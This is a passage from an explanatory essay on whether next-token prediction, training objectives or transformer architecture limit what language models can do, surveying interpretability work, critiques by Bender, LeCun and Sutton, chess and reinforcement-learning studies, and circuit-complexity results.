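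The conclusion could still be true even if the inference is a fallacy. Most collections of hammers and strings produce no harmony, and whether they do depends on how the parts are organised. Millière and Buckner also accept that such an argument can be valid if it comes with evidence that the kind of system described is inherently incapable of the task.

### Alexander's comparison with evolution

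Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten, explains the mistake as confusing levels of optimisation. Evolution favoured genes that helped people survive and reproduce. The genome is too small to hold everything a person needs to know, so it produces a brain that can learn. According to the theory of predictive coding, the brain does much of its learning by predicting its next sensory input and adjusting its connections to make better predictions. A child learns to add partly because addition correctly predicts the teacher's next word after "three plus three is". Alexander compares AI companies to evolution, and next-token prediction to sensory prediction.

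A person doing a sum thinks about steps such as carrying the one, not about reproduction or predicting sensations. Alexander concludes that a training objective explains how a system came to have its internal processes but does not describe them. Calling a model "just a next-token predictor" does not explain how it solves a problem, any more than calling a mathematician "just a survival-and-reproduction machine" explains how they solve one.

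The comparison is inexact, as Alexander admits. In his scheme, reproduction is the goal of the outer process, evolution, so it corresponds to the companies' pursuit of profit, not to next-token prediction. Predictive coding is also a theory about the brain, not an established account of all human learning. People can test a prediction by looking again or asking someone, whereas a model in pre-training receives a fixed body of text. Evolution also depends on random mutations, while training adjusts the weights in the direction that lowers the error.

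How much these differences matter depends on what the comparison is meant to prove. People often believe the second premise because they think a system can do only what its training rewarded. Human evolution is enough to refute that, whether or not brains resemble transformers, because it selected for reproduction and produced beings that think. But the comparison gives little reason to expect that predicting text will produce thought, since evolution also selected for reproduction in oysters, which don't think.

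Alexander also makes a stronger claim, that the inside of a language model probably looks like a world-model, "the same as yours". The differences between brains and models do matter for this claim. LLMorphism is a recent term for people's tendency to see themselves as language models. *LLMorphism* (2026) treats this tendency as the reverse of the more familiar habit of seeing human minds in machines. In both cases, similar output is weak evidence of similar processes, so researchers have to look inside a model to find out how it produces its output.

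### What researchers have found inside models

Early evidence came from Othello-GPT, a small network that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on the board game Othello. It learned from millions of games written as lists of moves, such as F5 and D6, without being given the rules or a picture of the board. Its next move was legal 99.99% of the time. Othello has four possible opening moves, so the researchers also trained a version only on games that began with three of the four. Yetman reports that this version still made legal moves 99.98% of the time when tested on games with all four openings. It could not have looked up the games with the fourth opening, because its training data had none.

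Li and colleagues then used probes, which are small separate programs trained to read information from a network's internal activity. Their probes classified each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7%. This does not prove that the network used a representation of the board. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II* (2024), Millière and Buckner compare probing to dropping block letters into a pond. Good enough equipment might recover the word from the ripples, but the pond makes no use of it. Similarly, a powerful probe could itself have computed the board from traces of the move list.

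To rule this out, the researchers edited the activity that seemed to represent a square, as if its disc had changed colour. The network's predictions changed to match the altered board, even when no legal game could produce that board. So the network did use a representation of the board, which it had built because that helped it predict the next move.

Later work complicated the finding. Goldstein and Levinstein cite evidence that Othello-GPT works out its moves from the board using thousands of narrow rules instead of a few general principles. They also describe tests by Vafa and colleagues on games, navigation and logic puzzles, in which models that did well on standard measures varied in how coherent their internal models were. A navigation system with an incoherent map might give good directions normally but fail when a road is closed.

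In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic later traced how features in one of the company's commercial models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, influence one another on the way to an output. A feature is a pattern of activity that researchers can associate with a concept. They found that, given a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model represented Texas in an intermediate step before answering "Austin", and they could manipulate that step.

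The researchers also examined how the model writes rhymes. Given a first line that ended in "grab it", the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for possible rhyming words were active before the second line began, and they influenced the words that led up to the rhyme. The researchers had expected the model to look for a rhyme only at the end of the line. The model still produced one token at a time, but its computation took account of a word several tokens ahead. This is good evidence that a next-token predictor can look ahead. It is much weaker evidence about longer plans, because a line of verse is only a few words long.

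Some features also seem to represent concepts rather than particular words. In a post about the same research, Anthropic says that when users ask for the opposite of "small" in different languages, the same feature for largeness activates, and the model then translates the answer into the language of the question. The proportion of features shared between languages is more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. Statistics about French words alone would not explain this overlap.

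A study of line breaks comes closest to the original argument, because a line break is itself a token. Suppose a text has lines of at most 80 characters, and the current line has 74. If the next word is "understanding", the model should predict a line break first. But the model receives tokens, not characters, so it has to compute the current line's length, the maximum length, and whether the next word will fit. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. The network adds up the lengths of the tokens and represents the running total as a position along a curve in a space of several dimensions.

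In his account of the work, Alexander suggests that a curve is useful because a separate feature for each position would take 100 dimensions for a line of 100 characters, while a single number would be too imprecise. The network uses about six dimensions instead. Attention then twists the curves, which amounts to comparing the length so far with the length allowed. The network predicts the next token by counting and comparing.

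These results cover particular tasks in one model and come from the company that sells it. Other models may do the same tasks differently or less well. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* repeats the line-break test on several openly available models and finds that size alone does not determine how well a model does. An intricate process like the one in Claude 3.5 Haiku can also be narrow, since counting characters accurately doesn't help a model check an argument.

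Newer tools may make such studies easier. Goldstein and Levinstein describe "activation oracles", which Karvonen and colleagues introduced in 2026. These language models take a network's internal activity as input and answer questions about it in ordinary language. They have detected unwanted behaviour introduced by fine-tuning, although they were not trained on such cases. Goldstein and Levinstein think oracles partly avoid the problem with probes, because nobody has to train an oracle to find one particular feature. But a correct answer shows only that the information is present. Researchers would still need to intervene to find out whether the network uses it.

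### Bender and Koller's octopus

None of this answers critics who give a reason for the second premise. In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined two people on separate islands who talk by telegraph through an underwater cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus listens in. It has never seen a tree, but it learns the patterns of the conversation so well that it could take one person's place in small talk. Then one islander invents a catapult and tells the other about it. Bender and Koller argue that the octopus could not understand what the catapult is or predict how it works. They conclude that a system trained only on the form of language would fail a sufficiently sensitive test because it cannot connect words to the world.

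This argument identifies something the system lacks and describes a situation in which the lack should cause a failure, so it does not commit the redescription fallacy. But it is hard to show that text alone could never make up for the lack. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that a capable enough octopus could form hypotheses about whatever lies behind the messages, much as scientists form hypotheses about things too small to see. A language model also learns from far more than two islanders' small talk, including physics textbooks and many descriptions of catapults.

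Bender and Koller also argued that, to respond coherently to unfamiliar remarks, a language model would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of remark and reply. That would be true only of a system that looks up its replies, and Othello-GPT shows that a network trained on sequences alone can work differently. But Othello is an easy case because the list of moves fully determines the state of the game, whereas an islander's message about a catapult leaves out most of what matters.

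Colour is a harder case. Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick tested whether GPT-3, which was trained only on text, could match colour names to codes for amounts of red, green and blue. They gave it 60 examples from one part of the spectrum and asked about colours from another. As Yetman reports, the right name was among its top three guesses 34% of the time, compared with 13% when the researchers had paired names and codes at random. To check whether it had memorised the codes, they also shifted all of them while keeping the relations between the colours intact, and it did just as well, at 36%. The model had therefore learned something about how colours relate to one another without seeing any. It was still wrong most of the time, although the scoring was strict and counted "wine" as an error if the expected answer was "dark red".

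The octopus argument is strongest for text-only systems on subjects that people rarely write about in detail. It applies less well to models that also train on images, or that control a robot and receive feedback from it. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that these models can use essentially the same transformer architecture as text-only systems. If the argument establishes a limit, it limits what a system can learn from text, not what any token predictor can do.

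### What the mechanism can still tell us

In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) rejects outright the reductionist reading of his earlier paper, though he is often taken to side with those who say that language models are "just" next-token predictors. He did write in the earlier paper that a bare model "doesn't 'really' know anything", because all it fundamentally does is predict sequences. But he also wrote that a system built around such a model might in principle deserve to be described in terms of belief and reason. He now regrets some of his wording, and would say that many tasks could be "cast as" next-token prediction instead of "reduced to" it.

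Shanahan is mainly concerned with words. People use "belief" for creatures that can find things out and change their minds. A simple chatbot cannot walk over to a pot and see whether it is full of water. He thinks the word becomes more fitting with each ability a system gains, such as looking at pictures, running code or moving a robot.

He also advises keeping in mind how these systems work. A model completes "The first person to walk on the Moon was" with "Neil Armstrong", and "After the ring was destroyed, Frodo Baggins returned to" with "the Shire". The first answer is a fact about the world and the second a fact about a novel, but the model produces both by predicting a likely continuation. A user who remembers this has a reason to check fluent answers, particularly on subjects where the written record is sparse or wrong.

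Shanahan makes a similar point about logic. Every step a theorem prover takes follows a rule that preserves truth, so its users can trust its conclusions. A language model's argument may be just as good, but its users would need to find a similar process inside the model before they could trust it as fully. In 2022 he thought larger models might come to match a theorem prover's performance, so he was not predicting a limit on what they could do.

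One of his claims goes further, that the internal mechanisms of a bare model, "whatever they are", cannot in themselves be sensitive to whether a sentence is true. He is right if he means that the model cannot check a sentence against the world. But Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found that they could read the approximate locations of cities and the dates of events from the internal activity of Llama-2, a model trained only on text. Much of what people write about cities is accurate, so a network that represents their locations will predict the text better. To that extent, its internal states can depend on the facts, even though it cannot detect when its sources are wrong.

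If we know only that a system predicts tokens, we can say little about where it will fail. Grzankowski and colleagues imagine one model trained to answer questions about baseball and another trained to give advice on baking. Both predict the next token, but one can list the pitchers of famous games and the other can explain how to whisk an egg. To predict what each will get wrong, we need to know about its training data, and perhaps its architecture and tools.

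The inference from "it only predicts the next word" to "it cannot think" therefore fails, but a more specific argument from mechanism can succeed. It has to name an ability, identify something the ability requires, and show that the mechanism cannot supply it. For example, a pianist cannot make a held note grow louder, as a violinist can, because each hammer falls away from its string after striking and the sound then fades. But the fact that hammers strike the strings is no reason to deny that a piano can produce harmony. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) attempts the more specific kind of argument about the training objective.

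## Whether the training objective sets a ceiling

Critics who argue that a training objective limits a language model have named four things they say it cannot supply: ability beyond that of the people who wrote the training text, reliability over long answers, information about the physical world, and, for models later trained with rewards, any skill they did not already have from pre-training.

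### Exceeding the people who wrote the text

In pre-training, a model scores best when it gives high probability to what people wrote. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argued that this objective need not limit a model to human ability, because predicting a text can be much harder than writing it.

Predicting text can be harder than producing it. Suppose a web page lists products of two primes, each followed by its factors. Whoever made the list only had to pick two primes and multiply them, but a model that reads from left to right gets the product first, so it has to factor the number to predict what comes next. Similarly, a scientist reports a result by copying it down, but a model predicting the report has to anticipate how the experiment turned out. Even a careless writer's mistakes, which take no effort to make, are hard to predict. Someone who could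 predict them would need to know the writer very well, but would not have to be careless too.

The training penalty therefore still rewards improvement after a model passes the ability of the people who wrote the text. Yudkowsky also claimed that the task is "harder than being an actual human", and some readers of his post objected that this compares a task with a creature. People also face tasks that nobody does perfectly, such as predicting what their eyes will see next. Yudkowsky accepted a narrower reading, that human ability is not enough for all the tasks the objective rewards. This narrower reading is sufficient to answer the original argument.

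Rewarding an ability in training doesn't guarantee that any model will acquire it. In *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, Xinyuan Cao and Santosh Vempala use the example of a text that begins "The prime factors of 49990139543 are". A program can write such texts quickly by picking the primes first and multiplying them. But if factoring is as hard as most mathematicians believe, a model that produces one token at a time will fail once the numbers are large enough, so the objective rewards an ability that the network cannot have. Much of the prediction penalty that remains after training may also come from unimportant details, such as which of two synonyms an author chose.

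### Chess players better than their teachers

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested whether imitation alone can produce a model that is better than everyone it imitates. They trained three transformers, each with 50 million weights, on chess games from Lichess. The first model's training data included only players rated up to 1000, the second's up to 1300 and the third's up to 1500. The models received each game as a string of characters and learned to predict the next character. They got no board, no rules and no information about which moves were good.

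The researchers then rated each model in 300 games against Stockfish at three of its weaker levels. The model trained on players rated up to 1000 and the one trained on players rated up to 1300 both reached about 1500. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not play better than those players.

The gain depended on a setting called temperature, which controls how the program picks from the network's probabilities. In its usual form, a temperature of τ changes each probability *p* to

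$$p_i' = \frac{p_i^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/\tau}}$$

A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and as the temperature approaches 0 the program almost always picks the most probable option. Suppose that in some position 40% of weak players find the right move, and the other 60% divide evenly among six blunders. Because a low temperature favours the players' most common choice, a model that imitates them perfectly finds the right move 40% of the time at a temperature of 1, 73% of the time at 0.5, and practically always at 0.001, the lowest setting that Zhang and colleagues used.

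Without the vote, the original argument is correct. Zhang and colleagues proved that if every player contributes equally in every position, a model that reproduces the average of their play cannot play better than the best of them. The vote helps only if the players make different mistakes. If 60% of them fall for the same trap, the model at a low temperature will fall for it every time.

This may explain why the third model failed. The researchers measured how varied the players' moves were in common positions, and found less variety among players rated up to 1500 than among weaker players. They suggest that a player rated 1000 plays like a player rated 1500 who makes random errors, but that the same is not true of players rated 1500 and 2000. The explanation fits the results, but the variety measure leaves out most of the middle of the game, because positions there rarely repeat.

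Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, distinguish voting from two other ways a model can outperform its sources. They trained GPT-2 on text from simulated experts about a set of fictional facts. When 100 experts each knew only 20% of the facts and made independent errors about the rest, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly. Voting can fail with real people because they share misconceptions. A model may still do well by following whoever knows the subject, provided that people write more about what they know, as lawyers do about law. A model may also combine facts that no single source knew together. If one expert knows which city a company is based in and another knows who governs that city, a model that learned both facts might name who governs the company's home city.

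Training on human writing therefore does not limit a model to the level of the best author. But Zhang and colleagues warn that a model's ability to remove errors is not evidence that it can find solutions no human expert could. Combining knowledge is a more promising way to produce something new, although it still starts from what people have written. Go programs surpassed their human teachers in a different way, by learning from the results of their own games.

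### Compounding errors

LeCun's best-known objection concerns long answers. If each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones, the probability that an answer of *n* tokens is correct is

$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n$$

According to PPC Land's *lecun calls auto regressive llms doomed at nyu seminar*, LeCun's slide adds the condition "assuming independence of errors". Under that assumption, a model that averages one error per thousand tokens gets a 1,000-token answer right 37% of the time, and a 10,000-token answer right about once in 22,000 attempts. Halving the error rate only doubles the length of answer the model can produce with the same chance of being right.

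Correcting errors has a much larger effect. If the model corrects 99% of its errors, only one token in 100,000 leaves an uncorrected error.

| Length in tokens | No errors repaired | 99% of errors repaired |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 37% | 99% |
| 10,000 | 0.0045% | 90% |
| 100,000 | Effectively 0 | 37% |

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, points out that the algebra is valid and that the dispute is about its assumptions: a constant error rate, independent errors and no recovery. He proposes comparing the formula with a model in which the system is either on track or off track. If it leaves the track with probability *e* at each token and returns with probability *r*, the share of tokens at which it is on track settles at

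$$\frac{r}{r+e}$$

With *e* at 0.001 and *r* at 0.1, that is 99%, however long the text is. This measure is sensible for a solution in which later steps correct earlier ones, but poor for a document in which every line has to be right.

Whether errors are independent also matters. If wrong tokens come in bursts of ten, an average of one wrong token per thousand means about one burst per 10,000 tokens, so about 90% of 1,000-token answers have no errors. What counts as an error is unclear too, because a sentence can usually continue in many acceptable ways, and a token is not a mistake just because it differs from the one the author chose.

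Whether a model corrects an error depends on whether something reveals it. When a program fails its tests or a proof checker rejects a proof, the model can use the failure as a signal to revise its work. A false date in an essay produces no such signal, and if the date came from errors in the training data, the model has nothing to check it against. LeCun's argument is therefore much stronger for long factual prose written without sources than for code or formal mathematics.

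One defence of LeCun's position is that models never learn to recover from mistakes, because people rarely write a page of mistakes and then correct it. *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”* considers supplying the missing examples by interspersing every physics book with a model's errors and human corrections, which would require a dataset many times larger than the internet. It argues, however, that the fault lies in the data, not in producing one token at a time. Reinforcement learning provides some of the missing examples without human writers. The model makes its own attempts, including mistakes, and training favours attempts that recover and reach the right answer.

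### Learning to plan

The compounding formula assumes that a model has learned to predict each token well and makes only occasional mistakes. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction*, by Gregor Bachmann and Vaishnavh Nagarajan, describes a task on which training fails to produce a good predictor, a problem that no later checking can fix.

In one task, several paths of numbered points lead out from a central point. The model receives a list of all the links in random order, along with the number of the centre and the number of a goal at the end of one path. It has to write out the path from the centre to the goal. The easy method is to work backwards from the goal, because each point has only one link leading into it.

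In next-token training, however, the model sees the correct earlier tokens when it predicts each new one. From the second step of the path on, it can just find the link that starts at the point it has been given. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its trainer's reactions. Once the model learns the cheat, which happens quickly, it could still learn to plan only from the first step. To get that step right, it must do the whole backward search internally. If that search had five stages, with ten candidate operations for each, only one of 100,000 combinations would work, and a combination with four correct stages would do no better than a random guess.

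The results fit this explanation. After training on 200,000 examples, transformers and Mamba, a network of another design, chose the right path about as often as guessing would, half the time with two paths and a fifth of the time with five. When the researchers supplied a random first step, the models almost always followed that path to its end, whether or not it led to the goal. The same networks learned the task when they were trained to write the path backwards. Hiding the earlier correct tokens during training also worked on some of the easier graphs, but usually the networks could not learn the task that way.

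Later work has narrowed the claim. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, asked models for only the first step, which made the cheat impossible. A small transformer trained from scratch learned to find that step when the goal was three steps away, but not four. GPT-4o managed five with further training, and GPT-5.4 managed seven after seeing a few examples, with its hidden reasoning switched off. Xu and colleagues set a low bar for success, counting any result that was reliably better than guessing. The cheat is therefore only part of the difficulty, because a model also learns slowly when it gets no credit for a partly correct procedure.

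Xu and colleagues also found ways around the limit. Models trained on goals five steps away could handle up to eight, although training directly on six, seven or eight steps had failed. A model trained to write out the backward search before answering solved graphs requiring 20 steps after only 20 training updates. They also cite Saparov and colleagues, who used a mix of easy and hard examples to train small transformers to plan at least 15 steps ahead in a single pass. So the networks can carry out the procedure, but they often fail to learn it when trained on final answers to hard cases.

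Cao and Vempala's December 2025 theorem seems at first to contradict this. If a test of limited size can distinguish a model's next *k* tokens from real text, the model's next-token error can be reduced further. A model that already has nearly the lowest error possible for its size must therefore pass every such test. Their method trains a network, trains a slightly larger one, and keeps the first if the second is not noticeably better. The required network size grows only polynomially with *k* and does not depend on document length, so errors need not build up as the text gets longer.

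The theorem applies to recurrent networks, which process text while updating a fixed amount of memory, and not directly to transformers. It also assumes that training finds the network with the lowest error, which did not happen on Bachmann and Nagarajan's task. Together, the two results suggest that predicting the next token is an adequate objective for learning to plan, but that adjusting weights a little at a time may not reach a good solution. The theorem also guarantees only that the text will resemble the training data, including any mistakes in the data.

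### Whether text carries enough information

LeCun also argues that there is too little text in the world. IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026), a Chinese news report whose title says that training on text alone can never produce human-level intelligence, gives his calculation. A large language model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, nearly all the text publicly available on the internet, and each token takes about three bytes to store. At the upper end, that is

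$$3 \times 10^{13}\ \text{tokens} \times 3\ \text{bytes} = 9 \times 10^{13}\ \text{bytes}$$

or 90 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun puts the flow of information through the optic nerves at two megabytes a second:

$$16{,}000 \times 3{,}600\ \text{seconds} \times 2 \times 10^6\ \text{bytes per second} \approx 1.15 \times 10^{14}\ \text{bytes}$$

or 115 terabytes. He rounds both to about 100 terabytes. Reading the text would take a person thousands of years, but a small child has already taken in as much data through the eyes.

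These numbers are uncertain. Le (2025), in *Model Distillation*, records an earlier version in which LeCun assumed ten bytes a second for each of two million nerve fibres, ten times the later rate, and a smaller body of text. In that version, the child received about 50 times as much data as the text contained. *On the efficiency of human intelligence* (2023) argues for a rough figure of 474 kilobits a second for what the brain receives, without adding up all the senses. That comes to about 3.4 terabytes over the same 16,000 hours. The highest of these estimates is more than 300 times the lowest.

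Better measurements would not settle the argument. If the child and the model receive equal amounts of data, quantity cannot explain why the child understands the physical world better. The explanation has to be in what the data contain, which a byte count does not measure. An hour of staring at a wall takes up 7.2 gigabytes by LeCun's figures. A long physics textbook takes up about two megabytes, the same as one second of vision, but it contains the results of centuries of experiments that no child could repeat by looking around.

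LeCun's partial answer is that video does repeat itself far more than text, but a system needs that repetition to learn without labelled examples. A child sees thousands of objects fall and can work out what they have in common. People rarely write down that a cup stays on the table when they let go of it. This is a good reason to expect text-only models to be weak on everyday physical detail, but it doesn't depend on the number of terabytes.

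Children who are blind from birth are a harder case for him. They receive none of the visual data in the calculation and can still grow up as intelligent as anyone else, so general intelligence does not require 100 terabytes of vision. Their example does not show that text would be enough, because they can still touch, hear, move around and handle things.

How much physical experience matters also depends on the task. The Decoder describes a debate in which Adam Brown pointed out that language models solve Mathematical Olympiad problems that were not in their training data. LeCun replied that they still do not understand physical reality. Both could be right, because a proof about prime numbers requires no experience of falling cups. Human-level intelligence in LeCun's sense includes physical tasks, so success at mathematics would not refute him.

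The argument applies only to models trained on text alone, and many models now learn from images as well. LeCun told an audience at Brown University that developers of language models tend to ignore images, video and audio, according to Brown University (2026). He has a further argument that applies even when a model is given such data, about how the model learns from it. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* explains that a system trained to predict the next frame of a video, pixel by pixel, produces a blurry average. If a ball is equally likely to roll left or right, the single predicted image with the smallest average error shows a faint ball in each place. A language model avoids this problem because it can give each possible next token its own probability, whereas nobody can list every possible next image.

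His proposed alternative predicts an abstract description of the scene instead of its pixels. This may well be a better way to learn from video, but the blur comes from one way of scoring predictions. Systems that generate video by gradually removing noise can produce one sharp outcome at a time instead of averaging the possibilities. We would need tests to find out whether they learn enough physics in the process.

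### Imitation and experience

Richard Sutton makes a related objection that would apply even if models had unlimited text and video. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that language models learn what a person would say rather than what will happen. An animal tries something, sees the consequence and adjusts, but a model in pre-training takes no actions, so nothing that happens in the world can prove it wrong. He also denied that next-token prediction gives a system a real goal, because the prediction changes nothing outside the system.

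Patel suggested that imitation could give a model useful starting knowledge, which it could then improve through experience. Sutton replied that knowledge has to be knowledge of some truth, and that without a goal there is no right or wrong thing to say, so there is nothing to check the knowledge against. This seems too strict. A chess model trained only to imitate human games isn't trained to win, but what it learns is a good starting point for training a program that is, as AlphaGo's training showed for Go.

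Sutton's description fits pre-training much better than it fits the training developers now do afterwards. A model that writes a program, runs it and receives a reward when the tests pass is learning from the consequences of its own actions. But this learning normally ends before developers release the model, and using the model does not change its weights. Sutton wants systems that keep learning throughout their lives. His objection identifies a real difference between people and most current models, but it does not show that models trained with rewards have a ceiling.

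### Whether rewards add new abilities

A further objection is that reinforcement learning only makes a model more likely to do what it could already do. Researchers test this with a measure called pass@*k*, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem is correct. If a model makes *n* attempts and *c* of them succeed, the standard estimate is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

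The fraction is the probability that *k* attempts drawn from the *n* are all failures. With one success in ten attempts, pass@5 is 50%.

Training can raise a model's success rate on a single attempt while reducing the number of problems it can solve in many attempts. Suppose a base model solves one problem on 10% of attempts and another on 1%. After training with rewards, it solves the first on 90% of attempts and never solves the second. Its average single-attempt success rate (pass@1) rises from 5.5% to 45%. But with 500 attempts at each problem, the base model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model would solve only one.

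In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yang Yue and colleagues (2025) found that models trained with rewards did better with one attempt, but their base models caught up and overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On Minerva, a set of university-level science and mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion weights was about nine percentage points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, a base model solved 23 at least once in 1,024 attempts, while its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others.

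Some of those successes could be luck. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would have about a 64% chance of including the right one. Yue and colleagues therefore read the steps in the solutions to some of the hardest problems, and found that the base models had usually produced at least one valid solution. They found the same pattern in programming, where a lucky guess is much less likely to pass the tests.

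Researchers at Nvidia reported contrary results a month later. In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for more than 2,000 steps, far longer than usual, on 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and following instructions. Success on the first attempt rose by about 15 percentage points in mathematics and 55 in logic puzzles. The trained model also solved some puzzles that the original model never solved, however many attempts it had.

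The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Liu and colleagues also found that on some mathematics tests, the trained model solved fewer problems than the original when given 128 attempts at each. The gains that looked like new abilities came mostly on tasks where the original model was weak, such as unfamiliar logic puzzles. Yue and colleagues had concentrated on subjects that pre-training covers heavily. Liu's starting model had already learned from a stronger model's written reasoning, so the study compares two stages of post-training and cannot show exactly what pre-training alone had supplied.

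Later experiments used invented tasks to control what a model had already learned. Lifan Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, taught a model a set of made-up operations on strings of letters. They then used rewards to train it on combinations of two operations, and it improved at longer combinations it had not practised. Training it to imitate correct solutions to the same problems did not have this effect. In December 2025, Charlie Zhang, Graham Neubig and Xiang Yue reported in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* that training with rewards extended what small models could solve in 128 attempts, but only when the training problems were at the edge of their ability. The models learned little from problems that were too easy and nothing from those that were far too hard.

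These results make sense because training can only favour a successful attempt if the model makes one. If a model succeeds once in a million attempts and developers run only a thousand, it will probably never receive a reward. But this limit moves as training proceeds. A model that becomes reliable at two-step problems will sometimes solve three-step ones, and can then learn from those. AlphaGo Zero began with random moves and still became better than every human player. It played against itself, so one side won every game and it always had something to learn from. Research mathematics has no such opponent, so a model that can't yet solve any of the problems gets no successes to learn from.

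The original objection is also trivially true in one sense. A language model gives every token some probability, however small, so a base model could in principle produce any solution by chance. But a proof of 1,000 tokens, each with a probability of one half, would turn up about once in 10<sup>301</sup> attempts, so saying that an ability was "already there" is meaningful only for a stated number of attempts. Even if a base model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, raising that rate to nine in ten is a large gain in capability for anyone who cannot check a thousand answers.

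### Traces of next-token prediction

A training objective can affect a model's behaviour without setting a ceiling on its capability. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), Thomas McCoy and colleagues predicted that models trained on next-token prediction would do worse when the correct answer was unlikely text, even on tasks where likelihood should make no difference. They tested this with a cipher that shifts each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, so the decoding procedure is the same for every message. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence, but 13% when it was an unlikely one. When it made errors, it often replaced the right words with more natural ones.

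The researchers repeated the test in 2024 with o1, an OpenAI model that had learned through reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. It decoded 92% of the likely messages and 47% of the unlikely ones. Accuracy on unlikely messages had more than tripled, but a gap remained. The model also tended to write more reasoning tokens when the answer was unlikely.

GPT-4 and o1 are old models, so their scores don't show how well current models decode ciphers, and an agent that can run code could solve any of these messages with a short program. The direction of the errors is more informative, because McCoy and colleagues predicted it from the training objective before running the test, and it persisted in a model that developers had trained further for a different purpose. Users therefore have a specific reason to check an answer more carefully when the truth would be surprising.

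## Whether the architecture sets a ceiling

Developers can replace a bad training objective without changing the network. An architecture could set a harder limit, because some tasks may be impossible for it whatever weights training gives it. Mathematicians have proved limits of this kind since the 1960s, beginning with the perceptron, a simple neural network from the late 1950s.

### The perceptron and exclusive-or

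A perceptron with two inputs multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results. It outputs 1 if the total is greater than a threshold θ, and 0 otherwise. Exclusive-or is the function that equals 1 when exactly one of the two inputs is 1. To compute it, a perceptron would need weights that satisfy four inequalities, one for each pair of inputs:

$$
\begin{aligned}
(0,0):&\quad 0 \le \theta \\
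(1,0):&\quad w_1 > \theta \\
(0,1):&\quad w_2 > \theta \\
(1,1):&\quad w_1 + w_2 \le \theta
\end{aligned}
$$

Adding the two middle lines gives *w*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub> > 2θ. Since θ is not negative, 2θ ≥ θ, so *w*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub> > θ, which contradicts the last line. Training therefore cannot find weights that work, because none exist.

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved much more than this in their book *Perceptrons* (1969). They studied perceptrons whose input is a picture made of black and white points. Each of many detectors examines some of the points, and a final unit takes a weighted vote. Such a perceptron can decide whether the number of black points is odd only if at least one detector examines every point. This problem is called parity, and exclusive-or is the version with two inputs. Deciding whether the black points form a single connected figure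 requires detectors that examine more and more points as the picture grows. Adding detectors does not help if each one examines only a few points.

An extra layer removes the limit. To compute exclusive-or, one unit outputs 1 if the sum of the inputs is greater than 0.5, and another outputs 1 if the sum is greater than 1.5. A final unit subtracts the second output from the first and outputs 1 if the result is greater than 0.5. When both inputs are 1, the first two outputs cancel and the final output is 0, as exclusive-or requires. Researchers knew of such networks well before 1969, but had no good general method for training them. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, which calculates how much each weight in every layer contributes to the error. They used it to train networks with a middle layer on exclusive-or and parity.

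Minsky and Papert's theorems still hold, but they cover only networks without the extra layer. Minsky and Papert also guessed that research on networks with more layers would be sterile, and they labelled this an intuitive judgement. Anyone who took their book to show that neural networks had no future was relying on that guess. Similarly, researchers have since proved limits on transformers that still hold, but developers changed the systems so that the limits no longer applied to them.

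### What a transformer can do in one pass

The results on transformers compare them with circuits made of simple gates. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate if at least one is, and a MAJORITY gate if more than half are. A NOT gate reverses its input. The depth of a circuit is the number of gates on the longest route from input to output. TC<sup>0</sup> is the class of problems that such circuits can solve when their depth stays fixed however long the input is, and their number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. These circuits can therefore do many operations in parallel, but only in a fixed number of stages.

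*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys theorems about what transformers can compute. A transformer with a fixed number of layers that answers immediately can solve only problems in TC<sup>0</sup>, if the precision of its numbers grows no faster than the logarithm of the input's length. Researchers prove this by replacing each part of a layer with a small circuit of fixed depth. Because the number of layers is also fixed, the combined circuit has a fixed depth too. The circuit needs MAJORITY gates to compute the averages that attention takes.

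TC<sup>0</sup> includes even multiplying and dividing numbers of any length. But real networks round their numbers to a fixed number of bits. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that this rounding makes a transformer weaker on very long inputs, limiting it to what circuits without MAJORITY gates can do. Such circuits cannot compute parity, so Minsky and Papert's problem reappears in a far more powerful kind of network. A little extra precision for longer inputs removes this limit.

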